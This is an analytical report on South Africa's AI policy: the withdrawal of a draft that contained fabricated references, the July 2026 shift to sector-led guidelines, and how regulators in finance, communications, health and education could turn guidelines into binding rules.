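The MPs' concern was reasonable. The officials' failure to disclose their use of AI may explain how the false references got into the draft, but not why the references were still there when Cabinet approved it. Malatsi had promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, but the DCDT has reported disciplinary steps only against these two officials, whom iAfrica described as involved in the drafting.

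Jordan-Dyani told the committee that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks and that the department intended to finish the process within 60 days. The investigation was still open in mid-June, according to ITWeb, and the DCDT does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

Neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani wanted to stop officials using AI, so the DCDT wrote an internal framework for its responsible use and said it would formalise its expectations on disclosure, validation and accountability. It is also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for other departments. The requirement to validate AI output is probably the most useful part, because a colleague can look up a reference without knowing who or what produced it, whereas disclosure depends on the user's honesty.

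### Whether the references discredited the proposals

Fourie told News24 that doubts would now extend beyond the error "to the credibility of the entire document". Malatsi came to share that view, telling MPs that only a full reset could protect the policy's integrity, according to The Citizen. In *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy*, Malisa-van der Walt (2026), a researcher on information integrity at Stellenbosch University, also treated lost trust as the main problem for the redraft. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026), whose submission on the 2024 framework was a genuine entry on the list, called for more transparency, scientific rigour and expert oversight.

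The opposing view is that the proposals can be judged without the references. The DCDT held this view before Malatsi overruled it, though its obvious interest in playing down the error is a reason for caution. DLA Piper had no such interest and was scathing about the lack of verification, but it took much the same approach in practice. The firm assessed the withdrawn proposals on their merits and found shortcomings unrelated to the bibliography, such as no answer on who would pay for the Superfund.

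The draft's footnotes support this second view up to a point. Twenty-two of them are in the definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning. Two others give the sources of a planning method and of a quotation from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. None of these notes cites any of the five false articles. The passages that propose the seven new bodies, the risk levels and the sector strategies have no footnotes. The case for or against the Superfund, for instance, does not depend on the invented articles.

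Readers could not trace the draft's proposals to any real research. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had described its process as "evidence-based", but readers would have had to guess which of the 67 entries in the reference list supported which proposal. Even the forecast that AI would contribute about $19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030 had no citation. The reference list was the main sign that anyone had studied how to govern AI in South Africa, and most of the journal articles it listed on that subject turned out to be fake.

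The false references therefore matter more for some proposals than for others. Whether people should be able to challenge an AI-driven decision is largely a question of principle, so readers can weigh the DCDT's reasons for themselves. But readers had to rely on the department's research for factual questions, such as whether existing regulators could audit algorithms or which uses of AI do the most harm in South Africa. The false references left them little reason to trust that research.

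Withdrawing the whole document gave the government the chance to change the policy's design as well as remove the false entries. The DCDT could have deleted those entries, checked the rest and republished the same proposals. That would have addressed News24's findings, but not the objections that lawyers and investors had already raised to the proposals.

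## What changed in July 2026

On 29 July 2026, three months after Malatsi abandoned the April draft, van Rooyen reported that the government would "provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own" AI strategies. TechCentral's headline called the plan "radical". The report did not come with a draft, and Cabinet could still change the plan.

It is less certain who described the change. TechCentral files the article under the name of Jeanette Morwane, the acting deputy director-general at the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies. In May she had given the target date for publishing the redraft, according to Channel Africa's *SA targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, so she may well have been a source for the July report. But TechCentral may have filed it that way only because it mentions her.

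### Who would write what

In April the DCDT had planned a national policy, separate "National AI Policy Guidelines" and sector strategies. Van Rooyen's description covers the guidelines and the strategies, so the role of the policy itself is unclear. The redraft could consist largely of guidelines, or it could set out principles and leave the guidelines for later.

The choice affects who gets a say, because the Presidency's framework requires public comment on a policy but not on separate guidelines. Suppose the DCDT wanted hospitals to tell patients whenever an AI system had read their scans. If the rule were in the policy, doctors and patients' groups could object before Cabinet adopted it, but they might first see a separate guideline in its final form.

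A sector also has no single institution to write its strategy. In finance, the National Treasury, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Reserve Bank could each claim that role. It is unclear whether the working groups from the April draft survive. Without them, a department or a regulator would have to take the lead. The strategy would probably depend on which one did, since a department would tend to concentrate on the services it pays for and a regulator on the firms it licenses.

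Accounts of the sectors' role differed before July. In April, SAnews paraphrased Deputy President Paul Mashatile as saying the policy would establish "national priorities, norms, and sector-specific strategies" in manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade. Taken literally, this meant the central government would decide what the strategies contained. The law firm Michalsons told its clients that sectors would write their own implementation strategies once Cabinet had adopted the policy. The July design matches Michalsons' account much better than Mashatile's.

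It is not known whether a sector would have to write a strategy. "Leave" could mean that the government is delegating a duty or offering a choice. Cabinet could make it a duty for departments, at least politically, by instructing each minister to produce a strategy by a certain date. It would have less control over independent regulators such as the Reserve Bank, which do not take orders from a minister as a department does.

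Someone would also have to check the resulting strategies. In April the DCDT gave itself this job and promised to step in when sectors disagreed. That might catch two strategies that contradict each other, but it may miss a weak strategy that contradicts nothing. If the education department left out half of the national guidelines, no other sector would have a reason to complain, and the omission would be found only if someone were assigned to compare the department's strategy with the guidelines. The government has not publicly given anyone that task in the new design.

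### The April and July designs compared

The government has confirmed very little about the redraft beyond its general direction, so the fate of many of the April proposals is unknown.

| Element | April draft | Reported design | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National principles | Core principles to guide all sectors | Cabinet wants "national standards"; the guidelines may contain them | Unknown |
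| National guidelines | A separate document, due in 2026/27 | Central government provides guidelines | Kept |
| Sector strategies | Sectors adopt strategies based on working groups' roadmaps | Sectors write their own | Kept, though the working groups' role is unclear |
| Central bodies | Seven, including a regulator and an ombudsperson | No confirmed decision | Unknown |
| Risk levels | Four, from unacceptable to low | No confirmed decision | Unknown |
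| Binding requirements | Planned first for the most harmful uses | No confirmed decision; guidelines alone bind no one | Unknown |
| Timetable | Final policy in 2025/26, sector strategies in 2026/27 | Redraft before Cabinet by March 2027, then public comment | Changed |

The new timetable also delays the sectors' work. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft is due before Cabinet by March 2027. The 2026/27 financial year ends that month, so public comment will probably fall in 2027/28, as will any sector strategy that waits for the final policy. A sector could start earlier, but it might have to rewrite its strategy when the national guidelines appear.

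The risk levels are a harder problem for a sector-led design. If the government keeps one national scale, each sector only has to place its own uses of AI on it. If sectors write their own scales, the same product could face different duties depending on who buys it. Software that analyses voices for signs of stress might be a medium risk to a call centre and a high risk to a clinic, and its developer would need to know both classifications before designing its tests. Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview*, written about the April draft, said the tiered approach needed careful outlining so that everyone knew their responsibilities. That need is greater if sectors set their own tiers.

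The April draft contained a long list of duties, but Baker McKenzie (2026) described it as a roadmap of principles, priorities and guidelines "rather than binding rules at this stage", which would inform later legislation and regulation. If the redraft leaves out all the requirements for high-risk systems, South Africans would therefore keep their current protections but lose a plan for adding more. That plan had dates but no identified legal power to put it into effect.

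The draft's reach could shrink in a similar way. The draft applied to everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI in the public and private sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Communications and Digital Technologies closes consultation*. National guidelines could address the same people, but the detailed work would happen only in sectors that took it up.

### How radical the change was

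Most of what van Rooyen reported was already public. Broadcast Media Africa reported that the DCDT had presented a "sector-based" AI policy at a streaming industry conference on 25 February 2026. Before the July report, Mmoto had also told MPs that the policy would be overarching and that sector-specific regulations would have to come separately, according to iAfrica's *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027*. But he spoke of binding regulations, whereas under the July design sectors write strategies.

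In April, TechCabal contrasted South Africa with Nigeria, where a proposed law would require licences, audits and annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, and with Kenya, where a bill would impose criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes. "South Africa is doing the opposite," it wrote. TechCabal was describing an older version of the policy, but the gazetted draft also relied on existing sector regulators.

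The clearest precedent for the July design came about ten months earlier, when Dumisani Sondlo, the DCDT's AI policy lead, told the GovTech 2025 conference, "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy." According to Daily Maverick's *SA’s draft AI policy drives ubuntu into the algorithm*, the policy would instead offer each sector a choice of governance options, including risk-based frameworks and guardrails. Government bodies would coordinate between the sectors rather than impose rules on them.

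Sondlo's statement may have meant only that the DCDT would not send Parliament a bill along with the policy, which would leave room for an AI Act later. That would fit the 2024 framework and the April draft, both of which kept future legislation open. Or it may have meant that the government intended to manage without new AI laws altogether. That is difficult to reconcile with the April draft, since most of the draft's new bodies would have needed an Act.

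The July design looks like a break from the seven central bodies but a return to the earlier plan in Sondlo's speech. Even his version had some central institutions, since Daily Maverick listed a funded AI Institute among the policy's ambitions. Whether the July design is a real break depends mainly on what happens to the seven bodies, and the government has not publicly settled that.

In the foreword to the April draft, Omega Shelembe, then acting director-general of the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, singled out the Ethics Board and the ombudsperson as signs of the policy's commitment to transparency and accountability. Dropping them would remove two proposals that the department had used to introduce the policy.

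Parliament's communications committee apparently sees no need for new institutions. Its chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko (also known as Sangoni), spoke at an AI governance symposium held by the technology investors Naspers and Prosus on the day the July report appeared, though there is no evidence that the two events were connected. She said the committee believes existing institutions are "sufficient and just need to be better coordinated" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). She called ICASA, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission a "powerful trio" already dealing with problems caused by AI products.

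To coordinate them, Sangoni-Diko pointed to a forum of technology and media regulators. Its members are ICASA, the Film and Publication Board, the Information Regulator and the authority that manages South Africa's .za internet addresses. The forum leaves out two of her three powerful regulators and the financial regulators. It also has no regulator for health or education, and neither did the April draft's own AI forum. Existing institutions may well be sufficient, but this forum would do little to coordinate them across the economy.

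Malatsi's own party, the Democratic Alliance (DA), proposes a different approach in its *AI Policy* (July 2026). The party complains that the government's framework overregulates the industry and neglects investment in infrastructure, but its first remedy is to establish a regulatory body and introduce new laws to encourage the ethical use of AI. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes and guidelines for the government's own use of AI. The programme does not bind Malatsi as minister, but it makes it harder to assume that he would remove every central body on principle.

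The matter was no clearer by late November. Officials rewriting the policy said they had no mandate to brief MPs on it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An Act would be compatible with Sangoni-Diko's view in July, because it can give existing regulators new duties without creating another regulator.

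The headline is weak evidence that some of the bodies are gone. The April draft already included national guidelines and sector strategies, so a journalist who knew that draft would have had little reason to call their reappearance radical unless something else had changed. The central bodies are the most likely to have changed. But headlines can exaggerate, and merging seven bodies into one office would be a large change that still left a central institution in place.

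### Whether guidelines can set national standards

On 5 June, less than eight weeks before the July report, Cabinet said the rework should ensure the policy "establishes national standards on the ethical use of AI" (SAnews). Cabinet did not explain what it meant by standards. A DCDT guideline is enough if Cabinet meant a common description of good conduct, but not if it meant a minimum that every bank, school and hospital must meet.

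For example, a national guideline might recommend that anyone refused a service by an AI system be able to ask a person to reconsider. The financial regulators might adopt it and set a deadline for the review. The housing department might adopt it without a deadline, and the education department might decide that its staff are too busy to do reviews. South Africa would then have a national standard on paper, but a student and a borrower with the same complaint would get different treatment.

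Sondlo's menu adds to the tension because it lets each sector choose, while a national standard is supposed to apply whatever the sector prefers. The government could have both by making only a few items compulsory. Cabinet could ask every minister to include those items in their sector's strategy, though that alone would not bind private companies.

Some national minimums already exist in law. For example, no sector strategy can lower the protection that POPIA gives people against automated decisions. A modest version of Cabinet's aim would be to explain how such laws apply to AI and add guidance on what they don't cover.

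Sangoni-Diko told the July symposium that current laws deal well with what goes into an AI system, such as the quality and privacy of data, and with what comes out, such as labels and transparency. But she said they are "largely silent on what happens in between", when a system gets from data to a decision. She called this the "reasoning governance gap".

She is right that South Africa has no general rule on the subject, but in some cases where POPIA permits an automated decision, the organisation must give the person enough information about the underlying logic to respond. Extending this requirement to every AI system would be difficult because even developers often cannot explain exactly how a large model reached a particular answer. A national standard could more realistically require organisations to test how a system behaves, record the results and make a person accountable for its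 decisions. Sondlo had already said in 2025 that "there must be a human who is held accountable."

### The government's reasons for relying on sectors

The government gave most of its reasons before July 2026, in support of the April draft and earlier versions. Those reasons probably also shaped the July design. The withdrawal may have added a more practical reason, since guidelines take less research to defend than a plan for seven new institutions.

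Cabinet's main reason in April was that "AI deployment and risk profiles differ across sectors", which ITWeb quoted in its report on the approval. They do differ, and that is a good argument against giving a hospital and a television station identical rules, but it is a less complete argument for dividing the rules by sector. A bank may use AI both to answer questions about opening hours and to refuse loans. The risks of those two uses differ far more than the risks of the bank's chatbot and a hospital's chatbot. Rules based on how a system is used would handle this better, and they could be national.

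The argument from legal powers is stronger. The DCDT wrote in the April draft that its proposals fell under the mandates of various departments and public entities, and that carrying them out would therefore take the whole of government. A sector-led design at least gives the planning to the people who would have to act on it. The DCDT could have made the same argument against several of its own proposed central bodies, which would have depended on powers other institutions already held.

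The speed of AI development is another reason. In April, the DCDT doubted that traditional policymaking and regulation could deal with a technology developing this quickly. Sangoni-Diko made a similar argument from Parliament's side, saying that AI "does not evolve in legislative cycles". She cited the long-running dispute over set-top boxes, the devices that let older televisions receive digital broadcasts, where newer technology arrived while policymakers were still working on the old one. She also said that only 33 of 178 countries had enacted AI legislation, most of them in the European Union. If she counted every EU member, 27 of the 33 share a single law, and South Africa is not unusual in lacking an AI Act.

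Guidelines are faster to change than an Act, but in a sector-led system changing them is only the first step. Departments may have to write each change into a dozen strategies before it affects a hospital or a bank, and a slow department could take longer over its strategy than Parliament would over a short law. The approach will be fast in sectors with a capable regulator that already wants to act, but there is little reason to expect it to be fast elsewhere.

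Sondlo gave the most candid reason in 2025, when he called making the policy "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough". A department is sensible to avoid detailed rules on subjects it does not understand, but the sectors may not know enough either. A menu of options helps them only if they can judge which one suits them, and a department that has never tested an AI system may choose the least demanding one.

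Government bodies differ in how ready they are to adopt AI. Ravi Bhat, who works on AI in Africa for Microsoft, told Daily Maverick that the revenue service had been the fastest organisation in South Africa to adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Bhat was praising a customer, but the revenue service handles the data of 14 million taxpayers and has reason to invest in such tools. He warned that heavily regulated organisations that had not moved to cloud or digital services could struggle because they get stuck on governance and security approvals. Those organisations would be writing AI strategies while still sorting out their basic computer systems.

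Daily Maverick called the policy "a big bet on coordination" because the policy assumed that sectors would develop robust governance when given options rather than mandates. That description was fair in 2025 and fits the July design even better. A government that admits it lacks knowledge could reduce the risk by lending its few specialists to weaker departments, or by having those departments adapt a strategy already tested in another sector. Either would cost much less than seven new institutions, though someone at the centre would have to organise it.

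## How a guideline becomes a rule within a sector

A national AI guideline will bind a bank, a hospital or a school only if someone with legal power over that sector turns it into a rule. In finance, a few national regulators hold most of that power, and two of them have been studying AI since 2024. In health and education, it is shared among many more authorities, including the nine provincial governments.

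### From advice to penalty

No Act obliges the DCDT to write the guideline in the earlier example, which would let anyone refused a service by an AI system ask a person to reconsider. If the DCDT never writes it, the sectors will lack a common starting point but keep all the powers they already have.

A sector's institutions would then add the guideline to their AI strategy. They might decide which services it covers, how quickly the reviewer must answer, and which body will make it compulsory. No Act requires a sector to write an AI strategy. A regulator can make rules without one because its power comes from its own Act. If a sector published a strategy, even a good one, and did nothing more, the refused customer could quote it but would have no legal right to enforce it.

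The guideline gets legal force only at the next step, and there are four main ways to give it that force.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Example of the power | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A minister | The health minister, under the National Health Act of 2003 | The Office of Health Standards Compliance can order a clinic to fix the problem, and can fine it if it does not |
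| Regulator's standard | A sector regulator | The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) and the Prudential Authority, under the Financial Sector Regulation Act of 2017 | A financial penalty or the loss of a licence |
| Licence condition | A sector regulator | ICASA, under the Electronic Communications Act of 2005 | A fine, an order to stop, or in serious cases the loss of the licence |
| Code of conduct | The Information Regulator, often at an industry's request | A code for one industry or profession, under POPIA | The same consequences as a breach of POPIA's own conditions |

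Making guidelines binding is a slow process that largely removes their advantage of speed. Before the financial regulators can make a standard, they must publish a draft, explain why they need it and what effects they expect, allow at least six weeks for comment and submit it to Parliament.

If nobody turns the guideline into a rule, it may still have some effect through a broader legal duty. POPIA, for instance, requires organisations to take reasonable measures to secure personal information and to take generally accepted security practices into account. If most companies followed a national guideline on securing AI systems, the Information Regulator could cite it when investigating a company that did not. The company could reply that its own method was just as good, so this route is much less certain than a rule.

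Once a rule is in force, breaches of it have to be found. A regulator can demand records, inspect firms and investigate complaints, and a firm that receives a penalty can challenge it before a tribunal or court. But a regulator without staff who can interpret a model's test results would depend heavily on complaints, and a customer may not know that an AI system made a decision about them.

### Finance: a sector that started early

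South Africa splits financial regulation between two authorities. The Prudential Authority, which is part of the Reserve Bank, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Each can make binding standards, either alone or jointly with the other.

The financial sector has had a binding rule on automated financial advice since well before the DCDT began work on a national AI policy. Under requirements issued in 2017, a firm that offers such advice must have competent staff, adequate technology and internal controls, and it must monitor, review and test its algorithms. Hlophe and Mabetha (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector*, cite this as an example of how South Africa already regulates such systems. The rule covers advice, not lending, but it is roughly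 what a national guideline on testing would look like once a regulator made it compulsory.

Hlophe and Mabetha wrote their report for a joint study by the two authorities, which surveyed the industry between October and December 2024. About 2,100 institutions responded, and 220 of them (10.6%) used AI.

| Type of institution | Responses | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 21 | 52% |
| Payment firms | 54 | 50% |
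| Pension funds | 22 | 14% |
| Investment firms | 1,107 | 11% |
| Insurers and brokers | 744 | 8% |
| Non-bank lenders | 102 | 8% |

Banks had the highest figure in the FSCA and Prudential Authority's *Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority release report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but it represents only 11 of the 21 banks that took part, in a country with 67. Participation was voluntary, and Hlophe and Mabetha acknowledge that the two-month window may have kept out larger institutions that needed internal approval to respond. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time in AI. It is better evidence that banks were well ahead of insurers than of how many banks use AI today.

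The gap in planned spending was just as wide. Five of the 11 banks planned to invest more than R30 million in AI during 2024, while 62% of the investment firms that used AI planned to spend less than R1 million. Hlophe and Mabetha also suggested monitoring how far firms were using AI to benefit themselves rather than their customers.

The share of AI users with no method for explaining their models is 21% in the report's text but 34% in the chart beside it. The chart is almost certainly right, because its figures for banks, insurers and investment firms alone add up to about 66 institutions, or 30% of the 220. About a third of the firms using AI would therefore have struggled to comply with a rule that required them to explain what their models had done.

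The authorities then began working towards rules. In *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector*, a speech she gave in May as head of the Prudential Authority, Tshazibana (2026) set out three tasks: gathering better information, building skills and adjusting regulation. She wanted a common classification to separate low-risk uses, such as summarising meetings, from higher-risk ones, such as pricing credit, and specify the safeguards for each level. She expected a discussion paper early in the second half of the year and regulatory arrangements "probably by early next year".

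*Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus* (Malinga, 2026) reports that by July the Prudential Authority had introduced new standards on cyber security, cloud computing and the storage of data abroad. A bank that sends customer data to a model on a foreign company's servers would probably have to comply with these standards, even though they aren't AI rules.

The discussion paper took longer. In September the FSCA was waiting for principles from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, before making its own AI rules (Whitehead, 2026, *FSCA Holds Off on AI Rules Until Global Standards Body Reports*). The FSCA, the Prudential Authority and the Reserve Bank published the paper at the start of December. The FSCA said the benefits of AI were "real and documented" and added, "So is the governance gap" (Mawson, 2026, *Financial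 sector AI sprints ahead of rules*). The regulators are asking whether firms rely too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*) and whether the rules should be tougher (Whitehead, 2026, *South African Financial Regulators Open Consultation on AI in Banking and Insurance*).

A binding standard by early 2027 now looks unlikely, because the regulators would have to consider the responses, draft the standard and then consult again. They could issue guidance sooner. Even so, the financial sector has reached this stage without a national AI policy, following the Financial Stability Board rather than the DCDT. If the national guidelines arrive after the financial regulators have settled their approach, the DCDT may adapt its guidelines to theirs.

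### A bank's AI system refuses a loan

Suppose a hairdresser whose clients mostly pay in cash applies to her bank for R40,000 to renovate her salon. A model scores and rejects the application within seconds. She already has rights under two Acts.

Section 71 of POPIA begins by prohibiting organisations from making decisions about people based solely on automated processing that profiles them, if the decisions have legal consequences for those people or affect them substantially. The section lists creditworthiness among the things such a profile may cover, so it applies to a loan model.

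An exception for contracts treats approvals and refusals differently. If the bank had given the hairdresser the loan she asked for, it would have had no further duties to her under this section of POPIA. Because it refused, it must let her make representations and give her enough information about the model's underlying logic to do so. POPIA also allows automated decisions under a law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate safeguards.

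Hlophe and Mabetha say the safeguards for a refused loan include human review and an appeal mechanism, but Section 71 does not use those words. A bank might argue that it had complied by letting the hairdresser upload more documents for the same model to score. That would be a poor reading of the law, since representations have little point if no person considers them, but with a clear rule she would not have to argue about it.

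A bank might also try to avoid section 71 by having an employee approve each of the model's decisions, so that they no longer rest "solely" on automated processing. An employee who spends four seconds on each application adds little real review. Tshazibana raised a similar worry, asking whether the people who supposedly oversee AI would really catch problems or were "just sitting there to keep regulators happy".

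Section 62 of the National Credit Act of 2005 applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. If the hairdresser asks, the bank must tell her in writing the dominant reason for the refusal. If the bank relied on an adverse report from a credit bureau, it must also give her the bureau's name and contact details.

The two rights only partly overlap. A letter giving "insufficient verifiable income" as the reason might satisfy section 62, but to make useful representations under section 71, the applicant may need to know that the model counts only regular electronic deposits as income. She could then send the bank her cash records and ask it to consider them.

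Finding the dominant reason is harder with a complicated model than with a simple scorecard. One common method, SHAP, compares an applicant's score with an average score and divides the difference among the inputs. It might attribute most of the hairdresser's lost points to irregular deposits and a few to her short credit history. This explains how the model produced the score, but it doesn't show whether irregular deposits fairly measure her ability to repay.

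In its 2026 *Response to Consultation*, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) warned the Financial Stability Board that many people in developing economies work informally or have no bank account, so the data on them is incomplete and models may treat them unfairly. Section 61 of the National Credit Act lets lenders choose their own scoring models, but not models that sort people by race, sex or the other grounds on which the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination. Being paid in cash is not one of those grounds. A hairdresser paid in cash might still have a case if the model's treatment of cash income put women or black applicants at an unfair disadvantage, but she would need evidence about many other applicants that only the bank has.

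Four regulators could take an interest:

- **The National Credit Regulator** could act if the bank gave no reason or discriminated. It can take a lender to the National Consumer Tribunal, which can impose a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover or R1 million, whichever is greater.
- **The Information Regulator** could investigate under section 71 and order the bank to change its process. Ignoring the order is an offence, with an administrative fine of up to R10 million.
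- **The FSCA** could examine whether the bank treats customers fairly. It told the Financial Stability Board that in high-impact decisions about consumers, limited explainability "can be a regulatory breach".
- **The Prudential Authority** could ask whether a faulty model threatened the bank's soundness, but it would not normally take up one customer's complaint.

None of them would normally order the bank to lend her the money, because the National Credit Act lets lenders refuse credit on reasonable commercial grounds.

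A sector strategy could make the hairdresser's existing rights easier to use, though it would not create a new right by itself. The regulators could agree on one refusal letter that satisfies both Acts, decide what counts as enough information about a model's logic, and choose which of them receives complaints first. They could also plan regular bias tests so that evidence exists before anyone complains.

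The two main financial regulators could not make all this binding on their own. The trade minister is responsible for the National Credit Act and makes the regulations under it, and the National Credit Regulator was not one of the three authorities that published the December paper. The regulator is, however, a member of the Intergovernmental Fintech Working Group, which brings the financial regulators together and is developing a programme of work on AI. That group would be the obvious place to settle the details. A standard written only for banks would leave customers of South Africa's approximately 315 non-bank lenders with a less precise version of the same rights.

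### Communications: the minister's most direct route

Under the Electronic Communications Act, Malatsi, the DCDT's minister, can influence communications rules by making policy for the sector and issuing policy directions to ICASA. ICASA must consider them but does not have to follow them, and Malatsi cannot use them to decide who gets or loses a licence. The Constitution also protects ICASA's independence in regulating broadcasting.

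If ICASA agreed with a national AI guideline, it could publish draft regulations, allow at least 30 days for comment and then make them binding on its licensees. It could put some requirements into licence conditions instead. A separate committee hears complaints against licensees and recommends penalties to ICASA, which makes the final decision. If ICASA did nothing, Malatsi could issue another direction or ask Parliament to change the Act, but he could not write the regulations himself.

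In the withdrawn draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wanted ICASA to ensure fairness and non-discrimination in AI used to recommend content, manage networks and place advertisements. A mobile operator, for example, might use AI to decide which traffic to slow down when a network is busy. ICASA licenses the operator and knows how networks work, so it is well placed to check whether the system persistently gives poorer areas worse service. Recommendations are harder to check because many South Africans get them from foreign platforms that hold no ICASA licence.

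The department also said that the policy "actively repositions" ICASA for this work. ICASA would still have to find a basis in its existing Acts for each new duty. It probably has one for network management, but its power over the fairness of online advertising is much less clear.

### Health: several bodies for one machine

Health has no single regulator. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and a national guideline recommends that a doctor check every result. At least three bodies could make some version of that check compulsory.

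The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority licenses companies that make, import or distribute medical devices. The legal definition of a device includes software intended for diagnosis, so the authority could require the supplier to sell the system only for use under a doctor's supervision. The Health Professions Council of South Africa sets ethical rules for doctors and can suspend those who break them, so it could require a doctor to review the result before acting on it. The health minister could also add this review to the standards that the Office of Health Standards Compliance uses when it inspects hospitals and clinics.

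The choice of rule affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. A condition on the supplier does little if the hospital ignores the instructions. An ethical rule for doctors would not cover a nurse who uses the system in a clinic with no doctor. A standard for clinics would cover the nurse, but it might force the clinic to stop using the system. A health strategy would be valuable mainly because it would let all three bodies make this choice once, together, before they write conflicting rules.

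The April draft proposed pilot projects in predictive diagnosis and more guidelines for healthcare, and referred to POPIA's existing rules on health data, but it gave no health regulator a specific task.

### Schools: many authorities and no licensing regulator

Schools have no regulator that can withdraw licences and impose fines as the FSCA can. The minister of basic education determines national policy and the curriculum. Provincial departments run the public school system and employ most of its teachers. The South African Council for Educators can discipline teachers, and a body called Umalusi checks the quality of school examinations. Each public school's governing body adopts a code of conduct for its pupils.

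A guideline on cheating with chatbots could become binding through examination rules or through thousands of separate school codes. The examination rules would be uniform but cover only formal assessment. The codes could also cover homework but would vary with the knowledge and interest of the parents and teachers on each governing body.

Some uses of AI in schools are more serious than cheating. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed the "responsible use of predictive sets for early career guidance", which seems to mean using data to predict which careers would suit a pupil. If a school used such a prediction to steer a 14-year-old away from mathematics, it could affect her as much as a refused loan affects the hairdresser. Section 71 of POPIA might apply if the decision were fully automated, but no education regulator has the FSCA's powers, and no equivalent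 of section 62 covers her situation. An education strategy could identify that gap, but the minister or Parliament would have to fill it.

Universities would need separate treatment from schools, since they answer to a different national department and set many of their own academic rules. The education sector could easily end up with two strategies.

### What the provinces can decide

The April draft named agriculture, health and education as the three critical sectors. Schedule 4 of the Constitution lets both Parliament and the provincial legislatures make laws on agriculture, health services and all education below tertiary level, and provincial governments carry out most national laws on these subjects. Banking and telecoms are national matters, so the route from guideline to rule is simpler there than in the three sectors the government considered most important.

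A national department could still write the strategy for each of the three, but in practice it would need the provinces' agreement, because they would have to pay for much of it. If a national health strategy promised that a specialist would review every AI diagnosis, a province with few radiologists would have to hire more, send the scans elsewhere or stop using the system. Nine provincial strategies would fit local conditions better, but a supplier could face nine sets of requirements, and patients' protection would depend on where they lived.

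Under the Constitution, a national Act can prevail over a conflicting provincial law where, for example, a subject needs uniform norms and standards across the country. A sector strategy is not an Act, so a national department could not rely on this rule to impose its strategy on an unwilling province. The strategy would need the backing of a law or regulation.

In health and education, national ministers can at least negotiate with their provincial counterparts, through the National Health Council and the Council of Education Ministers. Under the National Education Policy Act of 1996, the education minister can also require a province that falls short of national policy to produce a plan within 90 days to correct this. A national policy on AI in schools would therefore carry more weight than an ordinary strategy if the minister adopted it under that Act, but the province's plan would not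 pay for computers or training.

The DCDT saw distributing AI governance "across government spheres and provinces" as an advantage of its approach. But it did not say whether a province should write one AI strategy for all its services or contribute to a separate national strategy for each sector, so a provincial health department could reasonably wait for instructions before doing either.

### Expertise and capacity

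The best argument for leaving rules to the sectors is that their regulators know what can go wrong. A financial regulator knows that a bank may call a decision human when an employee merely clicked a button, and a health regulator knows that a clinic may have no doctor. A single rule for both would probably be vague, such as "appropriate human oversight", and leave the difficult part to the sectors anyway. Sector regulators also already have inspectors, complaint systems and penalties, which a new AI regulator would take years to set up.

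Finance supports this argument, but it also shows how much capacity the approach needs. *FSCA builds AI guardrails as digital regulation expands* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the FSCA had revenue of R1.235 billion and a surplus of R119 million in the year to March 2026. The FSCA is also developing an AI framework as part of a programme to automate more of its own work. Yet it told the Financial Stability Board that it had a small team overseeing thousands of firms. It asked for advice on where to focus and complained that the board's proposed practices were written only for financial institutions, not for their supervisors.

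Supervisors need skilled people as well as money. Tshazibana said that both the industry and its supervisors were short of people with AI skills. In the 2024 survey, 53% of the firms using AI called a lack of talent a constraint. Regulators have to compete for those people with the banks they supervise, and a single bank planning to spend more than R30 million on AI in 2024 was budgeting at least a quarter of the FSCA's latest surplus. Supervisors also need enough skill to judge what firms send them. Tshazibana was worried about receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked properly.

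The FSCA collects levies from the firms it supervises, while ICASA and the Information Regulator have less control over their income because they depend on money that Parliament allocates. Provincial education departments have far larger budgets than any of these regulators, but they spend most of the money on teachers' salaries and don't necessarily have staff who can test an AI model.

Michalsons considered it a valid concern that dividing the work among many regulators could stretch South Africa's limited AI skills further. If finance, health, education and communications each need a team that can audit algorithms, they will hire from the same small group. Finance would probably get most of them, because it pays well and has already started. The sectors with the least expertise would then write the weakest strategies or none at all.

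In its April draft, the DCDT acknowledged that oversight institutions often struggle to keep pace with AI and that South Africa lacked "institutional capacity tailored for AI-specific risks". A plan that relies on those institutions has to include a way to strengthen them. The draft proposed continuing training within regulators but included no budget for it.

Supporters of the sector-led approach can fairly reply that POPIA still applies in a sector without a strategy, and that consumer and equality laws also cover many uses of AI. Michalsons adds that company directors already have a duty to govern AI responsibly. These laws set a minimum, but mostly in general terms. If the sector does not work out what they require of a diagnostic system or a career-prediction tool, individual patients, pupils and judges have to.

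The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) supports flexible guidance and stands to gain from the sector-led approach, but it warned the Financial Stability Board that where regulators are short of resources, a framework without firm requirements can "effectively become voluntary in practice". Firms choose the easiest measures, and supervisors have no minimum to hold them to. The FSCA asked the board for "a short list of non-negotiables" that even small firms would have to meet.

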